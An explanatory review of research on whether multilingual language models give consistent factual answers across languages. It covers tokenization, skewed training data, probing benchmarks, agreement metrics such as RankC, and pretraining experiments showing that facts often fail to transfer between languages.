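# Cross-lingual consistency of factual knowledge in multilingual language models

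## What it means for a model to answer differently by language

A multilingual language model is a computer program that has learned from text in many languages and can write in them. It can answer factual questions from its training alone, but its answer to a question sometimes changes with the language of the question. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers have studied it since about 2020 and still disagree about why it is often low.

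*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA2, a model Meta released in 2023, answered "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. Partway through the model's calculations, the English word for the correct answer, "Ottawa", ranked highly among the possible answers, but it fell in the ranking near the end. A simple lack of knowledge therefore does not explain the mistake.

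### Tokens and scripts

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model receives only each token's number on that list. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often in a sample of text, so common strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) point out in *Multilingual LAMA* that "Hamburg" is one token in mBERT, a multilingual model Google released in 2018, while the French "Hambourg" is two.

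A token's number doesn't encode its spelling or sound. At this stage, two languages therefore have something in common only if they share tokens, which nearly always requires the same writing system. Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, measured the overlap for four pairs of languages under a single vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. English and Spanish share pieces such as the "universi" in "university" and "universidad". Russian and Polish are related, and "our porridge" sounds almost the same in both, but Russian uses Cyrillic letters and Polish uses Latin ones, and their overlap was close to zero. The overlap was also close to zero for Hindi and Urdu, whose speakers can understand one another.

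When the researchers rewrote everything in Latin letters, the overlap between Russian and Polish, which their different scripts had hidden, rose to roughly the level of English and Spanish. Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam needed about three times as many tokens in their own scripts as in Latin letters. A language's token space is the set of tokens it uses, and one of the main disputes is whether separate token spaces also keep facts separate.

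### Layers, weights and training

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list based on the other tokens in the text. The list at any stage is called an internal representation. After the last layer, the model converts the final representation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. Researchers can apply this scoring step to a representation from a middle layer to see which words the model would have produced if it had stopped there, as Wang and colleagues did to find "Ottawa".

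The numbers that govern what each layer does are the model's weights. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can answer from its weights, without search or supplied documents. There are three ways to put a fact into them:

- In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A fact enters the weights because the text states it, often many times and in different words.
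- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions with good answers or text in one language.
- Model editing alters selected weights directly in order to plant or change a single fact.

An experimenter can use any of them to introduce a fact in one language and then ask for it in another, but the results may differ. Most studies examine finished models, which have been through pretraining and several later stages. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) object in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* that such studies do not show at which stage a failure to share facts began.

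### How unevenly the text is spread

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages, is one of the main sources of pretraining text, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Less than half of that archive is in English, but the models built from such material are weighted much more heavily towards English. Few developers publish the language shares of their training data, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and counting the texts in each language.

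| Share of text (%) | English | Chinese | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (estimate) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3 (estimate) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 (estimate) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

To check the method, Takase and Honda compared its output with the published figures for LLaMA2, whose training text was 89.7% English. The two rankings of languages agreed well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, which supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages. But the lean towards English is so large that an error of a few points wouldn't matter.

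Languages further down the scale differ just as steeply in how much training text they have. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), describes a training mix meant to resemble real ones, with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil. Researchers call the amount of training text in a language its resource level, and speak of high-resource and low-resource languages.

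The imbalance matters for facts because most facts do not appear in every language. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, give the example of Kreeda Bharti, an organization whose only Wikipedia article is in Hindi. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right founding year, 1992, when they asked in Hindi, but was often wrong when they asked in Hebrew. Here Hindi is the source language, in which the model mainly learned the fact, and Hebrew is a target language, another language in which someone asks for it. The drop in accuracy from source to target language is called the cross-lingual gap.

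Texts in every widely used language mention Canada's capital, so a model may have learned it separately in several of them. A correct answer in Chinese would therefore not show that the model had transferred the fact from English. A correct answer in Hebrew about Kreeda Bharti, which Hebrew texts are less likely to mention, would be much better evidence of cross-lingual transfer, the use of a fact learned in one language to answer a question in another.

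### How a question tests a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example ⟨Canada, capital, Ottawa⟩. They use a template to turn the relation into a question, such as "What is the capital of …? The answer is:". They then fill in the subject, run the model and compare its output with the object. To test another language, they translate the template and the names.

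A model can look inconsistent across languages without making a mistake, because some relations have several right answers. For example, it might name France as a neighbour of Germany in one language and Poland in another. Wang and colleagues dropped such relations and kept 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They also checked the whole answer rather than just its first token. When they asked BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model from 2022, which continent Vinson Massif is on, it answered "South America" in Chinese. The mountain is in Antarctica, but the Chinese names for the two continents begin with the same token, so a test that scored only the first token would have marked the answer correct.

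Another method is to give the model a list of candidate answers and see which one it rates as most probable. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) used ten candidates for "Steve Jobs worked for", including Apple, Nintendo and Berlin. They also warn that the facts in such tests come from databases like Wikidata, which cover some parts of the world much better than others. The results therefore apply mainly to encyclopedic facts about well-documented places and people.

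### The first multilingual probes

Two early studies that shaped this discussion worked largely with mBERT, a model trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages to fill in blanks in sentences. In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) wrote fill-in-the-blank sentences in 23 languages and tested mBERT and two similar models on them. Accuracy was below 15% even in English and Spanish, and below 5% in some low-resource languages such as Marathi and Yoruba.

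mBERT recalled few facts, and which ones it recalled differed by language. It recalled half of them in only one language and 3% in more than five. For most of that 3%, the answer was part of the subject's name, so the model could copy it. English and Dutch overlapped most. Of the facts that mBERT got right in at least one of the two, it got 34% right in both.

Kassner and colleagues extended the testing to 53 languages with a benchmark called mLAMA, in which the model chose from lists of candidate answers. They found reasonable results in 21 languages. In the other 32, mBERT scored less than 60% of what it scored in English on the same facts. Its errors also varied with the language of the question. When the sentence asked where something was created, the most frequent answer was Italy in Italian, Germany in German and the Netherlands in Dutch, although the facts were supposed to be the same.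 Choosing the most common answer across languages raised accuracy from 35.0%, for English alone, to 41.1%, evidently because some facts were easier to retrieve in other languages.

Kassner and colleagues concluded that mBERT does not store facts independently of language. They may be right, but their results do not establish this. A model with a single store of facts shared across languages could produce much the same pattern if, when uncertain, it tended to name a country where the query language is spoken.

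These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since mBERT is tiny by present standards. But Piratla and colleagues still found clear gaps between languages in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on facts that, like the founding of Kreeda Bharti, have a Wikipedia page in only one language.

### Less knowledge, different answers and misunderstood questions

Three things can go wrong when the language changes, and they are easy to confuse. The model may get fewer facts right, give a different answer, or fail to understand the question.

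The difference between knowing less and answering differently is clearest when a model gives the same wrong answer in every language. Qi and colleagues show a question to which BLOOM gave the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. The model got the fact wrong but answered consistently, which suggests that it draws on something common to the three languages. The 34% overlap for English and Dutch, by contrast, reflects both accuracy and consistency. Suppose a model gets twenty facts right in English and ten in Dutch, and all ten are among the twenty. The overlap is only 50%, although the model never contradicted itself on anything it got right in Dutch. Qi and colleagues therefore measure agreement separately from accuracy.

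Misunderstanding is harder to detect because it can look just like ignorance. Jiang and colleagues sorted more than 400 of mBERT's answers in English, Spanish and Greek by hand. About a quarter of the mistakes repeated the subject or part of it. In Greek, another 27% of the answers were words that could not name anything, such as "which". We can't tell much from either kind of error about whether the model had the fact, because it never produced the right kind of answer. When the model names the wrong city or company, it has at least identified the kind of answer required.

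Kassner and colleagues had the same problem with "X was born in …", which mBERT tended to complete with a year when they wanted a city. When they restricted the model to a list of candidates of the right type, average accuracy on multi-token answers rose from 3% to 17%. Some of that gain must come from a short list being easier to guess from, but at least part of the apparent lack of knowledge was a failure to identify the type of answer required.

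One of the best-known examples from this early work is ambiguous. mBERT correctly completed "Tencent QQ is developed by …" with "Tencent" in Chinese, but answered "QQ" in English. Jiang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the Chinese training text mentions the company more often. But "QQ" also repeats the subject, which is the most common type of error they found, and the model might have made that error even if it had stored the fact. The Toronto case is clearer. LLaMA2 evidently interpreted the question roughly correctly, since Toronto is a Canadian city, and the right answer was present in its middle layers, so the error arose in producing the final answer.

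### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for such differences, and each could be true of some facts and not others. Gaber and colleagues argue that the model stores facts separately for each language, because pretraining on languages with different tokens leads to compartmentalization, in which seeing a fact in one language hardly helps the model recall it in another. Wang and colleagues argue that the model stores the fact once, in representations shared across languages, but makes mistakes when it converts the answer into the target language. Piratla and colleagues argue that the model's most likely answer is the same in both languages, but its confidence is lower in the target language, so its responses vary more. The fourth explanation is that the sources disagree and the model repeats whichever version is common in the language of the question. This would explain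 why Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, got death tolls for airstrikes that were about 27% lower when they asked in the attacker's language.

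## How agreement across languages is measured

Testing these explanations requires a number for how far a model's answers in two languages agree, and that number depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Suppose they put 100 questions to a model in a source language and in a target language. It gets 60 right in the source language, 45 right in the target language and 42 right in both, which means 63 right in at least one. Researchers have turned counts like these into a percentage in at least four ways:

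| The 42 facts right in both languages, as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| all 100 questions | 42% |
| the 60 right in the source language | 70% |
| the 45 right in the target language | 93% |
| the 63 right in at least one language | 67% |

The 70% is the share of the model's source-language knowledge that is also available in the target language. The 93% is the share of its target-language knowledge that is also available in the source language, and it can be high even when the model knows far less in the target language. None of the four percentages depends on what the model answered on the 37 questions it got wrong in both languages. It may have given the same wrong answer in both languages on all 37 or on none.

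### Overlap of correct answers

Jiang and colleagues divided by the facts right in at least one language, and Wang and colleagues did the same:

overlap = facts right in both languages ÷ facts right in at least one

This measure rises with accuracy even if the model's knowledge in one language is unconnected to its knowledge in the other. Suppose a model is right with probability p in each language and its errors are independent. It is right in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². Dividing the first by the second gives an overlap of p ÷ (2 − p), which is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33, at 50% accuracy and 0.64 ÷ 0.96, or 0.67, at 80%. A model could therefore double its overlap by learning more facts in each language separately.

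By the same arithmetic, mBERT's 34% overlap for English and Dutch is far above chance. If errors were independent and accuracy were 15% in both languages, which is higher than mBERT achieved, the overlap would be only 8%. The higher overlap doesn't prove that the two languages draw on a shared store of facts, since some facts are easy in every language.

### Comparing whole rankings

Qi and colleagues wanted a measure that also counts wrong answers. For each question, they have the model rank a fixed list of N candidate answers in both languages, and they compare the two rankings from the top down. P@1 is 1 if both languages put the same candidate first, and 0 if they don't. P@2 is the share of the top two that the rankings have in common, in either order, and so on down to P@N. The agreement on one question is a weighted average:

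agreement = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

where the weight for position j is wⱼ = e^(N−j) ÷ (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + 1). Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the list matters most. The average over all questions is the RankC score for the two languages.

With three candidates, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose a model is asked which language *The Godfather* was originally in, and it ranks the candidates English, Italian, Russian when asked in English, but Italian, English, Russian when asked in Spanish. P@1 is 0, and P@2 and P@3 are both 1, so the agreement is 0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335. The overlap of correct answers is 0, because the model was right only in English.

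In another example from Qi and colleagues, the model wrongly ranks Italian first in both languages, and the other two candidates swap places between the languages. The agreement is then 0.88. This question would be excluded from the overlap measure.

With ten candidates, a model that always makes the same first choice in both languages scores at least 0.63, and Qi and colleagues treat scores around that level as highly consistent. Two random rankings of ten candidates score about 0.16 on average, because the expected value of P@j is j ÷ 10. The version of BLOOM with 3 billion weights averaged 0.25 across language pairs, which is not far above chance.

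RankC is only partly independent of accuracy, although Qi and colleagues present it as fully so. They report average RankC and average accuracy for nine models, and the models rank in the same order on both, from the smallest BLOOM (RankC 23.1%, accuracy 21.1%) to Google's mT5-large (32.3% and 33.4%). Some connection is unavoidable, because if a model ranks the right answer first in two languages, its first choices agree. RankC is most useful when accuracy is low in one of the languages. Across three models, it identified seven relatively consistent pairs of such languages that the overlap measure had underrated.

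Wang and colleagues rejected RankC because, they argue, it relies on predicting the next token, which had proved misleading in cases like Vinson Massif. This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' description of the method, which averages over all of a candidate's tokens. A more practical problem is that ranking requires the model's probabilities, and Piratla and colleagues point out that the leading commercial models do not provide them.

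### Comparing repeated answers

A researcher without access to the model's probabilities can ask the same question many times in each language and count the answers, which vary because text generation normally involves some randomness. The counts give a distribution for each language. The Jensen-Shannon distance is a standard way to compare two distributions.

Call the distributions P and Q, and let M be their average. For each answer, take the logarithm (to base 2) of its share in P divided by its share in M, and average these logarithms over P's answers. The result, D(P, M), measures how far P departs from the average. D(Q, M) does the same for Q. The distance is

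√(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M))

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose a model always dates Kreeda Bharti to 1992 when asked in Hindi, but in Hebrew answers 1992 six times in ten and 1990 four times. The distance is 0.49, although 1992 is the most frequent answer in both languages. Now suppose it answers 1992 six times in ten and 1990 four times in Hindi, and the reverse in Hebrew. The most frequent answer now differs between the languages, but the distance is only 0.17. Anyone testing whether languages differ only in certainty therefore has to check the most frequent answer as well as the distance. They also need a baseline, because two batches of ten answers in the same language will usually differ a little.

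Piratla and colleagues use two related measures. For multiple-choice questions, they calculate a chi-squared distance by squaring the difference between each option's shares in the two languages, dividing by the sum of those shares, and adding up the results for all options. For free answers, they use a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between the average embeddings in the two languages.

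Embeddings carry traces of the language a text is written in, so an answer and its translation don't score as identical. Xing, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, scored the similarity of answers in 12 languages, with 1 meaning identical. Correct answers scored only 0.849 against their own translations, so GPT-3.5's 0.706 was closer to the practical maximum than it looks. Piratla and colleagues account for this by measuring the distance between correct answers and using it as their target.

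### Holding accuracy fixed

If a new method makes a model both more accurate and more consistent, the added consistency may come entirely from the added accuracy. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, devised a test for this. They sort each pair of answers into one of three groups: both right, one right, or neither right. They measure how often the answers in each group agreed under the old method, then calculate how much agreement the new method would produce if only the sizes of the groups had changed:

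expected agreement = sum over the groups of (old rate of agreement in the group × new share of pairs in the group)

The test was applied to a prompting method in which the model works on a question in several languages before it answers. On questions about general facts from Wikidata, in 13 languages, agreement rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. Greater accuracy alone was expected to raise it to 68.1%, so accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. The remaining 6 points are too large a difference to be due to chance.

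Those 6 points probably come mostly from shared mistakes. If a question has only one right answer, two right answers always agree, and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one. So, apart from errors in judging the answers, the agreement rate can change only where both answers are wrong. The method apparently led the model to make the same mistake in more languages, which counts as consistency but doesn't help the user much.

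However, as accuracy improves, the easier questions leave the "neither right" group, so the group's rate of agreement may change only because the remaining questions are harder.

### Benchmarks of widely documented facts

Earlier benchmarks had different questions available in different languages, so a score for English and Dutch might be based on different facts from a score for English and Greek. Qi and colleagues built BMLAMA to fix this by keeping only the questions from two older benchmarks, X-FACTR and mLAMA, that existed in every language. This left one set of 6,792 questions in 17 languages and another of 3,070 questions in 53 languages.

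Wang and colleagues built KLAR by selecting 2,619 facts from the 17-language version of BMLAMA. Many BMLAMA sentences have the answer in the middle, which doesn't suit models that generate text from left to right, so they rewrote the sentences as questions with the answer at the end. Both benchmarks allow a fair comparison between language pairs, but most of their facts, like Canada's capital, are too widely documented to test transfer between languages.

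The same limitation applies to the half of CLKT_X that covers real people. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) introduce this benchmark in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*. They drew 400 people at random from Wikidata and asked 1,200 questions, covering each person's year of birth, year of death and a place. The other half uses invented people to test whether newly taught facts transfer.

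Lasik and colleagues define consistency with English as the number of facts a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in English, but their results do not fit this definition. Meta's small Llama 1B model answered 252 questions correctly in English (21.00%) and 85 in Japanese (7.08%), so its consistency for Japanese could be at most 85 ÷ 252, or 34%. The published figure is 75.29%, which equals 64 ÷ 85. The researchers must have divided by the number of facts right in Japanese, and the model's scores for Polish, Chinese, Italian and French match the same method to two decimal places. The formula as printed would give Japanese a score of 64 ÷ 252, or 25.4%.

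Lasik and colleagues conclude that all their models have high consistency with English. Their figures show that when a model knows a fact in another language, it usually knows it in English too, but they don't show how often the reverse is true. Of the facts a model knows in English, the share it also knows in Japanese is about 25% for Llama 1B and 86% for Llama 8B, a much wider difference than the published 75% and 94%.

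Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, describe their benchmark as 10,000 country-related facts in 13 languages, made up of about 800 separate questions, each in all 13. Models have to name the country that a city, artist, politician, landmark or festival belongs to, and the answer is always one of 13 countries that the researchers matched with the languages. Some of the facts are famous, such as the location of Mumbai. Others are more local, such as the fact that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, which several models got right in Arabic but wrong in English and Swahili.

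Their transfer score compares how often a model errs on questions about the country matched with the language they are asked in and on questions about other countries. Llama-3-70B's error rates were 2.4% and 9.9%, respectively. A model gets a perfect score if the two rates are equal, even if it misses different facts in each language. Guessing can also distort the comparison, since a model that answered "Saudi Arabia" to every question in Arabic would get all the Saudi ones right without knowing any of the facts.

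### Benchmarks of local facts

To test transfer, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLEKTIC* from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt into German. They sampled 100 articles per language, each with at least 100 views that year, and had Google's Gemini write a question and answer from the opening sentences of each.

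Human annotators then removed questions about general knowledge and added any context a foreign reader would need. A Hebrew question about "Survivor", for example, had to specify the Israeli version. After translation and further checks, 384 questions remained, each in all 12 languages.

The benchmark assumes that a missing article means the fact is rare in that language. This is reasonable on average but can be wrong in some cases. One Hindi question concerns Pavagadh, a place that Piratla and colleagues also found on English and Korean web pages. Models answered it correctly in almost every language, possibly by drawing on the English pages.

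Goldman and colleagues report two scores. The "overall" score is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. The "transfer" score is the share of its correct source-language answers that it also gets right in the target language. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 41.6% overall and 65.0% on transfer, so it must have answered about 64% of the questions correctly in their source languages. GPT-4o scored lower overall (38.8%) but slightly higher on transfer (67.0%).

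Later studies use these names differently. The "transfer score" in Piratla and colleagues is the overall score of Goldman and colleagues, and "knowledge transfer" in Diskind and colleagues is accuracy in the target languages. On the overall score, Piratla and colleagues measured 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 23.7% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A model also loses points for facts it doesn't know in any language, so a score near 50% doesn't mean that half the facts fail to transfer. All three models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

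Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, cover more languages and ask about local topics without requiring that the facts be missing elsewhere. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions about popular Wikipedia pages in that language, after annotators excluded globally famous subjects. Translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the rest into English. The researchers can then ask a question about a Bengali radio station in both Bengali and English, and they call the difference in score between the two versions the mother tongue effect.

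In April 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average, 34.4%, but its scores in its best and worst languages were almost 35 points apart. It scored about 6 points higher when a question was in the local language. The models in this test are older than those Piratla and colleagues used, so these scores are even less current.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the mother tongue effect was 24 points and the average score was 27%. That would imply a score of about 3% on the same questions in English, which is hard to believe. Hupkes and Bogoychev count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference word for word, and they note that chat models often ignore the required format, especially in English. Formatting therefore probably explains much of the apparent effect.

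### Disagreement that does not come from the facts

A mistranslated question can make a model look inconsistent. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022), native speakers reviewed automatic translations of fill-in-the-blank sentences, rejecting 16% and amending another 20%. Yet the corrections changed the results by only a point or two, and only in a couple of languages. The effect was larger in MultiLoKo, where machine translation lowered models' scores by 2% to 34% compared with human translation.

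To check ECLeKTic, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant article along with each question, and its overall score rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. So faulty translation and judging can't explain most of the model's failures, although the article would also have helped it recognize unfamiliar spellings of names.

Names are a particular problem because they change between scripts and often have several accepted spellings. In one example from Diskind and colleagues, a model translating a Japanese question about a district built by the Spanish company Preconsa rendered the name as "Prikon" and then found no information about such a place. When Piratla and colleagues put names in their source-language form into target-language questions, the accuracy gap in Gemini 2.0 models shrank by 60–70%. Much of the apparent failure to transfer these local facts between languages may therefore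 come from models not recognizing names.

Spelling also complicates marking. Most recent studies use another AI model as the judge, because it can accept an answer that is worded differently. Diskind and colleagues found no errors when they checked 100 judgements by hand, but they warn that the judge may get aliases and partial names wrong. Piratla and colleagues found that their judge made slightly more errors outside English. Such errors can create an apparent gap between languages even when the answers are equally good. To avoid this, Piratla and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on questions whose answer is a year, which a simple program can check.

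In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) instead translate every answer into English before judging it. This method also has a drawback, because translation can change the answer. When they translated English answers into ten languages and back, the results should have matched the originals, but scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. These answers were long explanations, and translation should affect a single name or date less.

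The Western bias of many fact collections can also make a model's knowledge in other languages look worse than it is. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared local questions with questions translated from English and found that a model's score in the same language could differ by as much as 22 points between the two sets. The ranking of the models stayed the same. Translated questions may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but they are a poor way to identify the languages a model handles badly.

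Finally, a model may change its answer just because the wording has changed. Fierro and Søgaard gave mBERT and XLM-R, a larger multilingual model, sentences such as "Albert Einstein was born in …" and "Albert Einstein is originally from …". In English, mBERT gave the same answer to two such wordings only 53% of the time. The average across 46 languages was 43% for both models. Even adding a full stop at the end of the sentence lowered mBERT's agreement in Chinese from 51% to 46%.

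A translated question necessarily has different wording, so cross-lingual tests measure a model's sensitivity to wording along with any effect of language. Current models are probably less sensitive to wording than mBERT, but a better model doesn't eliminate the problem. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to ask each question in several wordings within each language and count only the disagreement between languages beyond what rewording alone produces.

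## The view that languages keep separate stores of facts

When a trained model answers correctly in two languages, it may have learned the fact once for both or separately in each. People outside the developer usually can't tell which, because they don't know how often the training text stated the fact in each language. The best evidence for separate stores therefore comes from researchers who train their own models and control which facts appear in each language. In their experiments, a model can be trained on a fact a thousand times in one language and still show almost no knowledge of it in another.

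### Invented facts at known rates

Gaber and colleagues used 2,048 facts about invented things, such as a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks. They had AI models expand each fact into 200 to 300 short texts per language, including advertisements, news items and forum replies. They spelled the names in each language's own script, so versions of a name in different scripts shared no tokens. They mixed these texts into the pretraining data of new models. Half of that data was in English and the other half was in Arabic or Russian.

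The facts were in 16 groups of 128. Each group had its own combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the other. The model might read one group 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English, for example. After training, the researchers asked five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language and fitted a linear regression:

accuracy in English = α + β₁ × (exposures in English) + β₂ × (exposures in Arabic) + error

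Here α is the accuracy the equation predicts with no exposures, β₁ is the accuracy gained per English exposure, and β₂ is the gain per Arabic exposure. The cross-lingual equivalence score, CL_eq, compares the two gains:

CL_eq from Arabic to English = 100 × β₂ ÷ β₁

The researchers calculate the score in both directions and average the results. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other language is as useful as reading it in the language of the question, and 0% means that it is useless. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't rise just because a model learns everything faster.

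A model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9% for English and Arabic, and one of the same size scored 1.9% for English and Russian. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9% for English and Arabic.

A score of 1% means that 100 exposures in another language help as much as one exposure in the language of the question. For the smaller English–Arabic model, the regression estimates that 1,000 English exposures produce a gain of 49 percentage points on the English questions, while 1,000 Arabic exposures produce a gain of 0.3 points.

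These scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the true value could be zero, or as high as the larger model's 5.9%. The interval reflects only variation between facts, but each score comes from a single training run, and another run might give a different result.

A straight line also describes the models' learning poorly, because accuracy rises quickly over about the first 300 exposures and levels off at around 1,000. When Gaber and colleagues fitted a curve with that shape, it matched the data better but gave even lower scores, and the apparent benefit of size disappeared. The smaller English–Arabic model scored 0.15% and the larger one 0.09%. They prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes the score hard to estimate precisely.

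Even a score of 1% could allow some facts to transfer. Reading a fact 20,000 times in English would be equivalent to reading it 200 times in Arabic, enough to learn a good deal. Reading a fact 50 times in English would add almost nothing in Arabic. This suggests that separate stores would matter most for obscure facts, although it is an extrapolation, since the experiment stopped at 1,000 exposures.

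### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and much else, so these scores don't show which difference keeps the facts separate. Gaber and colleagues therefore trained models on two copies of English. They doubled the vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, giving every token a twin with a different number, and encoded half the training text with the original tokens and half with the twins. The two "languages" differed only in their token numbers.

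CL_eq was −2.6% for the smaller model and −1.5% for the larger one. Scores slightly below zero are noise and mean that nothing transferred. Even when both copies contained the same documents, apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%. The copies didn't differ in grammar, culture or text quality, so these can't explain the result.

Each token has an embedding, which here means the list of numbers that first represents it inside the model. The researchers found that the embeddings of the two copies had a similar overall structure, but those of a word and its twin were no more alike than chance. The model had in effect learned English twice. The researchers then made the copies share various things:

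| What the two copies of English share | CL_eq |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.6% |
| 20% of each embedding | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding | 82.7% |
| 90% of each embedding | 95.8% |
| The 2% most frequent tokens, completely | 59.9% |
| Only the starting values of the embeddings | 78.6% |

Tying embeddings has a small effect at 20% and a very large effect at 50%. Sharing a few very common tokens also helps a lot, since the most common 2% make up half of running text. The study's low scores for English paired with Arabic and Russian, which use different scripts from English, may therefore not apply to languages that share an alphabet, such as English and Spanish.

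In the last row, each word and its twin started with identical embeddings, which training could then change. Gaber and colleagues conclude from the 78.6% that training pushes matching tokens apart.

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) reports a better result from identical starting values. The study trained models of about 1 million to 1 billion parameters on up to eight copies of English. One model trained on eight copies needed five times as many training steps as a model trained on a single copy to predict text equally well. When the copies started with identical embeddings, the extra steps were no longer needed. The two studies' results may differ because predicting ordinary text is a different task from recalling an invented company. Both suggest that a model can share what it learns between copies but usually doesn't do so by itself.

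### Attempts to join the stores

Gaber and colleagues tried two standard ways of bringing languages together during pretraining. Code-switching replaces random words with their translations, so both languages appear in the same text. Activation alignment adds a training objective that rewards the model for representing matching passages similarly. For English and Arabic, the best scores were 2.2% and 2.5%, too close to the original 0.9% to count as an improvement.

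Code-switching worked much better between the two copies of English, where it raised the score to 71.8%, probably because every token had an exact counterpart in the other copy, whereas an Arabic word may have several English translations or none that fits.

Howe and Wingate gave their models the same passage in two copies of English, one after the other. The models soon learned to convert one copy into the other almost perfectly, but their predictions of ordinary text did not improve. With eight copies, paired passages improved these predictions, although in the largest model the pairs had to make up half the training data. A model's ability to translate is therefore weak evidence that it stores facts in a form it can use in both languages.

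Word-by-word translation did help with real languages. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English one and kept the Arabic word order and grammar. A sentence meaning "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". If two Arabic words had the same translation, the team added a number to one of them so that software could turn the text back into Arabic. They spelled out words missing from the dictionary, 0.3% of the text, in Latin letters.

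This raised CL_eq for English and Arabic from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the larger one. For English and Russian, it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. The shared tokens evidently have to mean the same thing in both languages. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary, so that Arabic words became unrelated English ones, the score was only 3.0%. When they spelled all the Arabic in Latin letters without translating it, the score was −0.3%.

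Gaber and colleagues call separate token spaces "a fundamental barrier", but most of the separation between English and Arabic remained after they removed it. They suspect that imperfect translations and differences in grammar account for what remains. At the improved score of 12.6%, an exposure in the other language is still worth only about an eighth of a native one. The fitted curve gives an improved score of 0.49%, which would make 1,000 foreign exposures worth about 5 native ones instead of 126. Translation helps by both methods, but their estimates of how much differ widely.

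The method also has practical drawbacks. The translated Arabic needs about 30% more tokens, and the tokens don't indicate which language the model is writing.

### When small models merge two languages

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, found that models don't always store facts separately for each language. They trained tiny models, mostly with about 2 million parameters, to learn where and when invented people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages, each a set of sentence patterns made of random words. The names, cities and years were the same tokens in both languages.

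The models saw some facts in both languages and others in only one. On facts from one language, they were more than 99% accurate when tested in that language. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. Blum and colleagues explain the range by two properties of the data:

- A language is informative if knowing which language a text is in helps to predict its content. Spanish texts, for example, mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do.
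- A language is extractable if it is easy to recognize. A single Greek letter is enough to identify Greek.

Early in training, before a model has learned where people were born, it can improve its guesses by favouring cities that are common in the language of the text. If the language is also easy to recognize, the model comes to represent the two languages differently before it learns the facts. It then learns the facts within these separate representations, so facts learned in one language don't transfer to the other.

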